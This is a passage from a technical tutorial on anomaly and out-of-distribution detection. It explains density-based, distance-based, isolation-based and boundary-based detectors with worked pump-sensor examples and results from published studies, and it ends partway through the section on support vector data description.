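Only the first term depends on x, so this score ranks readings in the same order as their distance from the mean does. With several sensors, the Gaussian also needs a covariance matrix, which records how the readings vary together. The distance then becomes the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for those correlations. For d features, the detector must estimate d means and d(d + 1)/2 variances and covariances. That is 65 numbers for 10 sensors, and 131,840 for the 512 features that ResNet-18, a small image network, computes for each picture. With 512 or fewer pictures, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so some detectors estimate only the variances and ignore the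 correlations.

A Gaussian also has only one peak. Suppose the pump runs at low speed half the time and at high speed the other half, with vibration averaging 2 and 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 at each speed. A single Gaussian fitted to all the readings has its mean at 4, so it gives its lowest novelty score to a vibration that the healthy pump almost never produces. A Gaussian mixture adds several Gaussians together:

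p(x) = Σₖ wₖ N(x; μₖ, σₖ²),

where wₖ is the share of the data in component k. With one component for each speed, the density at 4 is about 1,500 times lower than at 2.

The usual fitting algorithm, expectation–maximisation, estimates how likely each reading is to belong to each component, uses those probabilities as weights to re-estimate the components, and repeats. The user has to choose the number of components. If there are too few, the mixture fills in gaps like the one at 4, and if there are too many, a component can shrink onto a single training reading, where its density grows without limit.

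### Kernel density estimation

A kernel density estimate needs no decision about the number of peaks. It puts a small bump on each of the n training examples and averages them:

p̂(x) = (1/nh) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h).

K is the shape of the bump, often a standard Gaussian density, and the bandwidth h sets its width. Suppose the engineer has five healthy readings: 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 at low speed, and 5.8 and 6.2 at high speed. To score a new reading of 6.0 with h = 0.5, note that 5.8 and 6.2 are both 0.4 bandwidths away. Each contributes K(0.4) = 0.368, and the other three contribute practically nothing. The density is therefore 0.737 / (5 × 0.5), or 0.295. The same calculation for four readings and three bandwidths gives these densities:

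| New reading | h = 0.05 | h = 0.5 | h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 (healthy, low speed) | 0.0011 | 0.372 | 0.131 |
| 4.0 (between the speeds) | practically 0 | 0.0013 | 0.121 |
| 6.0 (healthy, high speed) | 0.0011 | 0.295 | 0.096 |
| 8.0 (worn bearing) | practically 0 | 0.0003 | 0.050 |

With h = 0.5, the estimated density is more than 200 times higher for healthy readings than for faulty ones. With h = 2, the bumps merge, and the reading between the two speeds gets a higher density than a healthy one at high speed. With h = 0.05, each training reading has a density of about 1.6, but a healthy reading that falls between two of them has a density about 1,500 times lower and would probably raise a false alarm. A common method is to choose the h that gives held-out normal readings the highest density, which requires no anomalies.

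The method works well with few features and many examples. For a smooth density and the best bandwidth, the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the number of examples and d the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes about 2.4 times as many examples with one feature, 11 times as many with ten, and 67 million times as many with a hundred. The detector also has to store all the training examples and compare each new input with them.

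In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) fitted simple estimators to ResNet-18's features. In one test, the normal data came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as frogs and trucks. The OOD images were fairly similar photographs of other things. The kernel estimate had an AUROC of 0.60, a Gaussian mixture 0.63, and a single Gaussian without correlations 0.69. The single Gaussian also beat the other two in four of the remaining five tests, although it is the least flexible of the three.

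### Deep generative models

Deep generative models are neural networks that learn a distribution well enough to produce new examples from it. Several kinds also provide a likelihood, which here means an input's density under the model. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses the image and provides a lower bound on its log-likelihood.

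A normalising flow computes the likelihood exactly. It learns an invertible function f that turns an input x into a list of numbers z of the same length, so that the training data, once transformed, follow a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|.

The second term measures how much f stretches the space around x. For a pump with one speed, f(x) = (x − 2)/0.5 converts vibration into standard deviations from the mean and stretches the scale by a factor of 2. The density at x = 2 is therefore 0.399 × 2 = 0.798, which matches the ordinary Gaussian formula.

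A flow for images replaces this straight line with a long chain of learned layers. A typical layer splits its input into two halves and copies one half unchanged. Two networks take the copied half as input and produce a scale and a shift for every number in the other half. The layer is easy to invert because the same networks can recompute the scales and shifts from the copied half and undo them. The stretching term is also easy to compute because it is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

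A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 numbers, far too many for a kernel estimate. Flows can learn from tens of thousands of images because their layers apply the same small filters across the whole picture, which assumes that neighbouring pixels are related in similar ways everywhere. The data requirement is still large. According to *Geometry over Density* (2026), OOD detectors are usually trained on 50,000 to 200,000 examples and retrained for each new domain.

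### High likelihood for the wrong images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and used it to score SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39. Over 3,072 values, the gap comes to about 3,300 bits, so Glow assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph.

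The whole distribution of house-number likelihoods had shifted upwards, so the result was not caused by a few odd images. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder produced the same reversal, and so did Glow when trained on pictures of clothing and tested on handwritten digits. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. The gap was there throughout training, so stopping early would not have removed it. A Glow model trained on house numbers showed no reversal and gave CIFAR-10 photographs the lower likelihood.

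The problem also affects models newer than those of 2018. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026), Kim and Yoon trained ResFlow, a later flow model, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers. Flagging the images with the lowest likelihood gave an AUROC of 0.026, so flagging those with the highest likelihood would have given 0.974.

### Density and typicality

One explanation is the geometry of high-dimensional space. Nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions lie about √1,000, or 31.6, from the centre. The density is e^500 times higher at the centre than at that distance, but the region near the centre has so little volume that samples almost never land there. A detector that flags low-density points therefore treats the centre as the most normal point.

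Images of house numbers seem to lie closer to the centre of the CIFAR-10 distribution than CIFAR-10 images do. Nalisnick and colleagues found that the two sets have similar average pixel values but that house numbers vary less around them. In the Gaussian example, inputs with a quarter of the variance of normal data in each dimension lie about 15.8 from the centre, and their density is about e^375 times that of normal data. Fading a picture towards mid-grey reduces its variance, and this raised the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers.

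This suggests a test that rejects inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, accept a batch of M inputs if

|−(1/M) Σ log p(xₘ) − H| ≤ ε,

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. They set ε by drawing many batches of normal data that the model did not see in training. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, with false alarms on about 1% of normal batches. An ordinary t-test on the average likelihood did about as well, so the gain came mainly from looking in both directions.

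The test is much less useful when anomalies arrive one at a time among normal inputs, because a mixed batch can have an ordinary average. It also fails when OOD inputs have likelihoods similar to those of normal inputs. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. When the normal data were faces from the CelebA set, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs peaked at almost the same value, so no threshold on the average could separate them.

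Li and colleagues object that "typical" depends on which quantity the detector checks. In the Gaussian example, the centre is highly atypical if the detector checks distance from the centre, but typical if it checks the average of a sample's 1,000 coordinates, which is normally close to 0. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 lies at the usual distance, but its average is more than 31 standard deviations from 0.

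### Image complexity

The low variance of house numbers is part of a more general pattern. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, found that images which compress into smaller files get higher likelihoods. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 across their data sets. They also averaged the pixels in images of random noise over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. The likelihood rose at every step, although no version resembled a CIFAR-10 photograph.

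Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, explain this with a standard identity. If inputs come from a distribution Q, their average log-likelihood under the model is

E_Q[log p(x)] = −KL(Q ‖ model) − H(Q).

The first term measures how badly the model fits Q, and H(Q) is the entropy of Q. House numbers fit a CIFAR-10 model badly, which lowers their likelihood, but they also have low entropy, which raises it. If the difference in entropy is large enough, the model gives house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. This can happen even when the model fits the normal data perfectly, as in the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian example.

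A perfect model, however, would give zero density to any image that CIFAR-10's distribution cannot produce. If that distribution cannot produce house numbers, their high likelihood must be partly an error of the model. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept this point, which other researchers had raised, and conclude that poor fit may contribute to the high likelihood. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists a related explanation, that low-level features common to many image sets dominate the likelihood. The two explanations are compatible, since a flow that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate in photographs will predict smooth regions well in any picture.

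Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to the house numbers. Noise with a standard deviation of around 0.01, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, raised the AUROC from near 0 to near 1. The house numbers were still easy to read, so their meaning cannot explain the change. In a second experiment, the flow received only noise in place of each picture. The noise was stronger for pictures that a separate pretrained network scored as less similar to the training images. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.994. The separate network supplied all the information about what the pictures contained, and the flow did little more than measure the amount of noise.

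Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting L(x), the number of bits per dimension that an ordinary image compressor needs:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

with the first term also in bits per dimension. Suppose a flow needs 3.5 bits for a photograph and 2.4 for a house number, while the compressor needs 5 and 3. The scores are −1.5 and −0.6, so the house number now looks more anomalous. In their experiments with Glow, the correction raised the AUROC for house numbers from 0.083 to 0.950, and for handwritten digits from 0.001 to 1.000. It did less for photographs of other objects, where complexity is not the main difference. On CIFAR-100 the AUROC rose only from 0.582 to 0.736, and with a PixelCNN-type model and the same compressor it fell from 0.642 to 0.589 on a set called TinyImageNet.

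### Why a perfect density is not enough

Even without estimation error, density depends on how an engineer chooses to record the data, as the drops of glue showed. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that this choice can make the density the same everywhere. For the one-speed pump, an engineer could replace each vibration reading with the share of healthy readings below it, so that a reading of 2 becomes 0.5 and a reading of 4 becomes 0.99997. The change loses no information, because the engineer can always convert back. But the healthy data are now spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their density is 1 everywhere, every reading gets the same novelty score, and the typicality test accepts everything.

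A similar construction works in many dimensions, one coordinate at a time, under mild conditions. Le Lan and Dinh show that another invertible change of coordinates can produce almost any ranking. If s(x) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number, stretching one coordinate by p(x)/s(x) makes the new density exactly s(x). Even if the data must keep a fixed distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, some invertible change can still swap the densities of one normal point and one anomaly in two or more dimensions.

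They also give an example with ordinary pixel values. In a picture, about one pixel in a thousand is white, and almost all the rest are many shades of near-black. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the white pixels all fall within a tiny range of colours, and the near-black ones spread over a range a thousand times larger, so both have the same density. A density detector flags neither, but it does flag a few dark grey pixels that are hard to see.

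This argument rules out any general guarantee but, unlike entropy, it does not predict that house numbers in particular will score well. Density is still a reasonable score if the engineer can find features in which anomalies are likely to be spread fairly evenly.

### Likelihood ratios and the repairs compared

Dividing the model's density by that of a second, background model gives a likelihood ratio, which does not depend on the choice of coordinates. The entropy term also cancels on average. The compressor in Serrà and colleagues' correction is one such background model, since a file of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe two others, one that Ren and colleagues trained on randomly altered copies of the normal data and one that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on millions of unrelated images. Either background model is a guess about how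 the anomalies are distributed.

Kim and Yoon compared these scores using ResFlow. The method in the last row of the table doesn't use the flow. It scores each image by its similarity to the closest training image, using features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Column headings list the normal data first and the OOD data second, and the figures are AUROCs.

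| Score | CIFAR-10 / house numbers | CIFAR-10 / faces | Faces / CIFAR-10 | Digits / clothing | Clothing / digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.582 | 0.979 | 0.880 |
| Complexity correction | 0.794 | 0.625 | 0.574 | 0.341 | 0.881 |
| Typicality (single images) | 0.887 | 0.363 | 0.608 | 0.969 | 0.770 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.851 | 0.702 | 0.183 | 0.087 | 0.972 |
| Similarity, no flow | 0.995 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.945 |

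Every repair improves detection of house numbers but worsens detection on at least one other pair of datasets. The likelihood ratio does best among the flow scores when clothing is the training set and digits are the anomalies, but it falls far below chance when the two sets are swapped. A user who does not know what the anomalies look like cannot tell which repair to apply. The clothing column also shows that the reversal depends on the model, because Glow gave digits the higher likelihood in 2018 and ResFlow did not.

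The similarity score has an advantage over the flows because its network learned from a huge number of other photographs. Even so, its results suggest that useful features matter more than an exact likelihood for these image sets.

Another proposed fix combines the likelihoods of several models and penalises disagreement between them, but in 2019 Nalisnick and colleagues could not reproduce its published results. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that nearly all of these methods still reduce the model to one or a few numbers based on the overall likelihood.

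### Better models and diffusion scores

A density model that fits normal data better can be a worse detector, which suggests that poor fit is not the main problem. Li and colleagues tested how fit affects detection with a Gaussian mixture fitted to the features of ResNet-50, an image network trained on ImageNet. The mixture had one component for each class, and all the components shared a covariance matrix estimated from the data. They then moved this matrix step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores correlations and treats all features as equally variable. As the fit to normal data steadily worsened, the AUROC for detecting images of unseen classes steadily rose.

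They also trained flows of several sizes on faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 photographs. The worst-fitting flows were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, flows that fit better had a lower AUROC. A larger flow can therefore improve detection up to a point, but the user cannot find that point from the flow's likelihood on normal data.

Their last experiment used a diffusion model, the type behind many current image generators. A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to images. *SCOPED* (2025) explains that this teaches the network the gradient of the log-density at each noise level, which gives the direction in which a small change to the image raises its density fastest. Following these gradients from an image to pure noise yields a likelihood. The model's error in predicting the added noise is a score that takes less computation. Using this error, Li and colleagues found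 that a diffusion model trained on ImageNet detected plant and animal photographs from the iNaturalist dataset fairly well but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures. It could often restore the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

Järve and colleagues suspected that pixels were the problem, so they trained a diffusion model on ResNet-18's features instead. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.87 on similar photographs and 0.92 on very different images, compared with 0.60 and 0.61 for the kernel estimate on the same features. With 200 ImageNet classes as the normal data, its AUROCs were 0.52 and 0.64, below the single Gaussian's 0.71 and 0.77. Järve and colleagues think their network may have been too small or poorly trained for so many classes. Better density estimation clearly helped on CIFAR-10, so Li and colleagues' finding does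 not always hold. But the diffusion model took about 200 minutes to train on a graphics processor and still did slightly worse than a score based on distance to the nearest training features.

Newer detectors keep the diffusion model but rely less on its likelihood. *EigenScore* (2025) reports that likelihoods and gradient sizes overlap heavily for normal and OOD images in a comparison involving CIFAR-100, so it measures how uncertain the model is about the clean image behind a noisy one instead. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* combines several statistics from different stages of the noising process. Reconstruction error can be as low for OOD images as for normal ones, or lower, so *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) adds a measure of how sensitive the network's internal features are. It reports an average AUROC about six points above the strongest earlier methods.

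*The Signal in the Noise* uses the flow to map each image to a space where normal data should follow a standard Gaussian, then tests whether the resulting numbers look like a sample from that Gaussian. This uses much more information than a single likelihood. The result still depends on the particular map the flow has learned. Le Lan and Dinh's swap shows that another map could fit the normal data equally well and place the same anomaly at an unremarkable point.

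## Detectors based on distance and isolation

A detector can also score an input without fitting a density, either by measuring how far the input lies from the normal examples or by counting how many random cuts it takes to separate the input from them. Both methods still rate inputs in sparse regions as more anomalous, but they need much less fitting than a mixture model or a normalising flow.

### Distance to the nearest examples

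A k-nearest-neighbour detector stores the normal examples. To score a new input x, it computes the distance from x to every stored example, picks the k smallest distances and averages them:

z(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − xᵢ‖, summed over the k nearest examples.

The five healthy pump readings in the kernel example were 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 5.8 and 6.2. With k = 2, each new reading's score is its average distance to the two nearest healthy readings. A reading of 6.0 scores 0.2, a reading of 4.0 (between the two speeds) scores 1.7, and a worn bearing at 8.0 scores 2.0. Some versions use only the k-th distance instead of the average.

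The choice of k matters in the same way as the bandwidth of a kernel. With k = 3, the third-nearest neighbour of the healthy reading 6.0 is the low-speed reading 2.4, which raises the score of 6.0 to 1.33. Every group of normal examples therefore needs at least k members, which is a problem when some normal classes are rare.

The score is closely related to density. If a ball of radius r and volume V around x contains k of the n examples, the density at x is roughly k/(nV), so a large distance to the kth nearest example means a low density. As with density, the ranking depends on how the engineer records the data.

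*An experimental evaluation of novelty detection methods* (2014) compared four widely used detectors from different categories on ten datasets and found that nearest neighbours was competitive overall by AUROC. Ten datasets is a small sample, and the comparison predates most deep detectors.

### Distance to a centre

Comparing every input with every stored example is slow, so some detectors first summarise the examples as clusters. The k-means algorithm starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each example to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. An input's score is its distance to the nearest centre. For the five pump readings, the centres are 2.0 and 6.0, so readings of 4.0 and 8.0 both score 2.

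If the training data contain a group of hidden anomalies, that group may get its own cluster centre and score as normal. A detector can guard against this by also considering cluster size. *Anomaly Detection*, a university lecture course by Irofti, Pătrașcu and Rusu, lists cluster size and other cluster-based criteria alongside nearest-neighbour distance. A 2003 method by He and colleagues, described in *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics* (2025), divides clusters into small and large ones, then scores a point by the size of its cluster and its distance to the nearest large cluster.

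The Mahalanobis distance, by which a Gaussian ranks inputs with several features, is a distance to a single centre:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the normal data and Σ is their covariance matrix. Suppose the engineer measures motor current and water flow, both in standard deviations from their means, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. One input has both values at +2. In another, current is +2 and flow is −2. Both lie 2.83 from the mean by ordinary distance.

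Healthy readings have a variance of 1.9 along the diagonal on which current and flow rise together, but only 0.1 across it. The Mahalanobis distance divides the deviation in each of these directions by the standard deviation in that direction. The first input deviates by 2.83 along the diagonal and scores 2.83/√1.9, or 2.1. The second deviates by the same amount across it and scores 2.83/√0.1, or 8.9. If the healthy data are Gaussian, a threshold of 2.72 gives a false alarm rate of 2.5% for two features, and only the second input exceeds that threshold.

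Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, explain that Mahalanobis distances stay the same when the data are rescaled or rotated, provided the estimates of μ and Σ transform along with the data. Like a single Gaussian, the Mahalanobis distance does not suit data from a pump that runs at two speeds.

### The local outlier factor

A single distance threshold also fails when normal groups differ in how tightly they are packed. Suppose one group of healthy readings runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, another runs from 50 to 100 in steps of 5, and a new reading has the value 2.0. With k = 2, its nearest-neighbour score is 1.05, while readings inside the loose group score 5. Any threshold low enough to flag the new reading also flags the whole loose group.

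The local outlier factor (LOF), which Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues introduced in *LOF* (2000), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It has four steps:

1. Find the k nearest neighbours of x. Here they are the readings at 1.0 and 0.9.
2. Compute the reachability distance from x to each neighbour o. This is the ordinary distance or the distance from o to its own k-th neighbour, whichever is larger. The second value acts as a floor that smooths out random variation among very close points. The new reading is far enough away that the floor has no effect, so the distances are 1.0 and 1.1.
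3. Compute the local density of x, which is 1 divided by the average reachability distance. Here it is 1/1.05, or 0.95.
4. Divide the average local density of the neighbours by the local density of x. Both neighbours have a density of 6.67, so the LOF is 7.0.

| Reading | Average distance to 2 neighbours | Local density | Neighbours' local density | LOF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tight group | 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
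| Inside the loose group | 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| New reading at 2.0 | 1.05 | 0.95 | 6.67 | 7.0 |

The readings at the ends of the two groups score only 1.25. Breunig and colleagues proved that the LOF stays close to 1 deep inside any cluster where reachability distances vary little, regardless of the cluster's density.

"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" suggests computing the local outlier factor (LOF) over a range of k, the number of neighbours, and keeping the highest value, since the LOF can rise and fall as k changes. It recommends starting the range at 10 or more, because with fewer neighbours some points can score well above 1 even in uniformly distributed data. Minimum values of 10 to 20 worked well on most of the datasets tested. On ice hockey statistics, this method gave the player Vladimir Konstantinov the highest score, 2.4. An earlier method with a fixed distance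 threshold had also flagged him.

A score of 2.4 has no fixed meaning, however. In very even data, a score of 1.1 may be unusual, while in irregular data a normal point can score 2. The ratio also exaggerates small deviations near very dense groups. If the sensor repeats the same value more than k times, the local density there is infinite, so the detector needs a special rule for duplicates.

LOF is still in use. *Making Euclid VIS Imaging AI-Ready* (2026) applies it with k = 100 neighbours to images from the Euclid space telescope, using 384 features that a neural network computes for each object. High scores mark objects for a person to inspect, since a sparse neighbourhood doesn't prove that an object is anomalous.

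### Isolation forests

An isolation forest separates points with random cuts instead of measuring distances. Fei Tony Liu, Kai Ming Ting and Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed it in 2008, and Donhauzer (2026) calls it arguably the most popular anomaly detector in *Extended Isolation Forest with feature sensitivities*. The algorithm builds each tree from a random sample of the data. It picks a random feature and divides the sample in two at a random value between that feature's minimum and maximum. It repeats this on each part until every point is alone or the tree reaches a depth limit. The path length h(x) is the number of cuts from the root of the tree to the point x.

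In one possible tree for four unlabelled pump readings (1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 8.0), the first cut falls at 5.1 and isolates 8.0. The second, at 1.9, isolates 1.6, and the third, at 2.2, separates 2.0 from 2.4. The path lengths are 1 for 8.0, 2 for 1.6, and 3 for the other two.

The worn bearing at 8.0 usually separates early because the chance that a cut lands in a gap is proportional to the gap's width. The gap between 2.4 and 8.0 takes up 5.6 of the range of 6.4, so the first cut has an 87.5% chance of isolating 8.0.

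The forest averages the path length over many trees and converts it into a score:

s(x) = 2^(−E[h(x)] / c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

E[h(x)] is the average path length, n is the sample size and H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i. The constant c(n) is the average path length in a comparable random search tree, so a point with that path length scores 0.5. Scores close to 1 indicate anomalies. For one feature, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived an exact formula for the expected path length. With c(4) = 2.17, it gives these values:

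| Reading | Expected path length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 2.38 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 2.93 | 0.39 |
| 2.4 | 2.50 | 0.45 |
| 8.0 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

In this example, the training sample included the anomaly. If the trees were built from only the three healthy readings, every cut would fall between 1.6 and 2.4, so a new reading of 8.0 or 800 would always end up with 2.4 and get the same score as 2.4. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) report in *Isolation-Based Anomaly Detection* that the method also works when the training sample contains no anomalies. Training without anomalies works more easily with several features, because an anomaly may be extreme in more than one, but the finding cannot hold for a single sensor.

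The forest is also less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data. Suppose the readings are 1.6, 2.0, 2.4, 4.0, 5.6, 6.0 and 6.4, and 4.0 is the anomaly. Its expected path length is 2.73, almost the same as the 2.74 of the healthy reading at 1.6, because isolating a point with neighbours on both sides takes at least two cuts. The nearest-neighbour score with k = 2 separates the two easily, giving the anomaly 1.6 and the healthy reading 0.6. Zheng and colleagues prove that a forest needs a wider gap around a central anomaly as the number of normal points grows. The forest's advantage is that this gap depends only on the data, while a nearest-neighbour detector can miss anomalies if the user chooses a poor k.

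### Bands and ghost clusters

Each cut in a standard isolation forest is perpendicular to one feature's axis, which distorts the scores. Hariri, Carrasco Kind and Brunner (2018), in *Extended Isolation Forest*, trained a forest on points from a round two-dimensional Gaussian. Scores should have risen evenly in every direction from the centre, but they were lower in bands along the two axes. A point at (4, 0) shares its second coordinate with the bulk of the data, so many cuts through the bulk also pass near it and lengthen its path. A point at (3, 3) is about as far from the centre, but fewer cuts pass near it.

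With two clusters, at (0, 10) and (10, 0), the bands cross at (0, 0) and (10, 10). The forest gave both crossings low anomaly scores, as if they were clusters too, although neither contained any data.

Hariri and colleagues fixed this flaw by cutting the data in random directions. Their algorithm draws a random vector n and a random point p within the range of the data, and sends x to one side if (x − p) · n ≤ 0. They trained the original and modified versions on 2,000 points and then added 200 anomalies. On the two-cluster data, AUROC rose from 0.869 to 0.999 and AUPRC from 0.303 to 0.997. On points scattered around a sine wave, AUPRC rose only from 0.430 to 0.504. They had designed these datasets to expose the flaw, so the gains are weak evidence of how much it matters on ordinary data.

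*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes another repair, iNNE, which replaces cuts with spheres. It draws a small sample and centres a sphere on each point that just reaches the point's nearest neighbour in the sample. An input inside a sphere gets a score based on the size of that sphere relative to the neighbour's sphere, much like LOF, and an input outside every sphere gets the maximum score of 1. This also solves the problem of the 8.0 reading after training on healthy data. The spheres around 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 have a radius of 0.4, so 8.0 lies outside all of them and scores 1.

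### Unequal scales and irrelevant features

Distances depend on the units of each feature. If healthy vibration varies by 0.5 millimetres per second and healthy pressure by 5,000 pascals, pressure determines almost the entire distance, and the extra vibration from a worn bearing barely changes the detector's score. Practitioners usually correct this by dividing each feature by its standard deviation in the normal data, or by using the Mahalanobis distance, which scales the features automatically. A standard isolation forest doesn't need scaling because it picks each cut within one feature's own range. The extended version does, because its cuts run in random directions and so combine features.

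Equal scaling still assumes that all features matter equally. Donhauzer's version of the forest lets the user make it more sensitive to some features by drawing the random cut directions unevenly. Donhauzer notes that this may have little effect when there are many features, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to every axis.

Irrelevant features are harder to deal with. Suppose all sensors vary independently, and a fault shifts one of them by five standard deviations. With 10 sensors, two healthy inputs are typically about 4.5 apart, give or take 1, while a faulty input is about 6.7 from a healthy one. With 1,000 sensors, two healthy inputs are about 44.7 apart, still give or take 1, and a faulty input is about 45.0 from a healthy one. Random variation in the other 999 sensors hides the same fault. This effect is called distance concentration. As noisy features accumulate,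 the differences between distances become small compared with the distances themselves. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes such anomalies as lost in low-dimensional subspaces.

High dimension does not always cause this problem. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) shows that distances due to noise grow with the square root of the number of features, d, but neighbours remain meaningful if the true differences in distance grow even slightly faster than the fourth root of d. A fault that shifts all 1,000 sensors by one standard deviation is easy to detect because it adds 1,000 to the squared distance between a faulty input and a normal one, and the ordinary spread of that squared distance is only about 89.

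The standard fixes are to remove uninformative features, or to run the detector on many small random subsets of features and combine the scores. A neural network can also produce a more compact set of features. Liu and colleagues report that isolation forests cope well with many irrelevant features, but with a depth limit of eight cuts, the chance that a path uses one particular feature falls from about 34% with 20 features to 0.8% with 1,000.

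### Masking and swamping

Anomalies in the training data can hide each other (masking) and make normal points look anomalous (swamping). *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) attributes both effects to the influence of outliers on the detection method. A single extreme value caused masking in Grubbs' method. A group of extreme values can also drag the mean and tilt the covariance ellipse, so that the anomalies fall inside it and some normal points fall outside. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) demonstrates both effects when contaminated cases pull a regression line towards themselves.

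Hubert and colleagues analyse two measurements, malic acid and proline, from 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance shows only three mild outliers, but a robust version shows eight. With all 13 measurements, seven wines stand out clearly by the robust distance and none by the ordinary one.

The robust version, called the minimum covariance determinant, estimates the mean and covariance from the h examples out of n whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, and therefore the smallest ellipse. Trying every subset would take too long, so the usual algorithm starts from a small random subset, estimates the mean and covariance, keeps the h examples closest to that mean by Mahalanobis distance, and repeats the estimates with those h examples. The determinant never increases from one round to the next, but a single run can converge to a poor solution, so the algorithm tries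 many starting subsets.

Setting h to about half of n protects against contamination of almost 50%, but discards a lot of information. With two features, the variance estimates are then about as noisy as ordinary estimates computed from only 6% as many examples. Re-estimating from every example that falls within the resulting threshold raises this figure to 45.5%. Hubert and colleagues also recommend having more than five examples per feature.

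For nearest-neighbour methods, masking depends on k. If unlabelled data contain three worn-bearing readings at 7.9, 8.0 and 8.1, each has two close neighbours, so with k = 2 all three look normal. Setting k to 3 or more exposes them, but a k larger than the size of a small legitimate group swamps that group, as happened with the two high-speed readings. Breunig and colleagues found the same conflict with LOF in a dataset with groups of 10, 35 and 500 points. The group of 10 stood out for k from 10 to 35, and the group of 35 began to stand out at k = 45. The user has to decide whether those 35 points are anomalies or a small normal class.

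Isolation forests have a similar weakness. If the three worn-bearing readings replace the single one in the small tree, the expected path length at 8.0 rises from 1.13 to 3.11, slightly above the 2.97 for the healthy reading at 2.0. The standard fix is to build each tree from a small random sample. If 100 of 10,000 readings come from worn bearings, a sample of 64 contains fewer than one of them on average, so one rarely masks another. Small samples also reduce swamping, because they leave fewer normal points close to the anomalies. If anomalies are too common for this to work, a user can try SCiForest, a variant with slanted cuts. *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) introduced it to find anomalies that occur in groups.

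## Detectors that draw a boundary around the normal class

A detector with a fixed threshold needs only one level set, while a density estimate determines the level set for every possible false alarm rate. Ruff and colleagues cite a principle from Vladimir Vapnik, a co-inventor of the support vector machine, that when data are limited, one should avoid solving a more general problem as a step towards the intended one. Boundary methods follow this principle by learning a single region directly. They are less flexible, since an engineer who later wants a different false alarm rate may have to retrain the detector.

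Tax and Duin (2001) point out that normal data constrain a boundary around the normal class only from the inside. Boundary methods therefore add a penalty that pulls the boundary inwards.

### The smallest ball

Support vector data description (SVDD) encloses the normal examples in the smallest possible ball. Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, also let some examples fall outside, so that a few odd readings do not force the ball to grow. For a ball with centre c and radius R, the problem is to minimise

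R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖xᵢ − c‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for each of the n examples.

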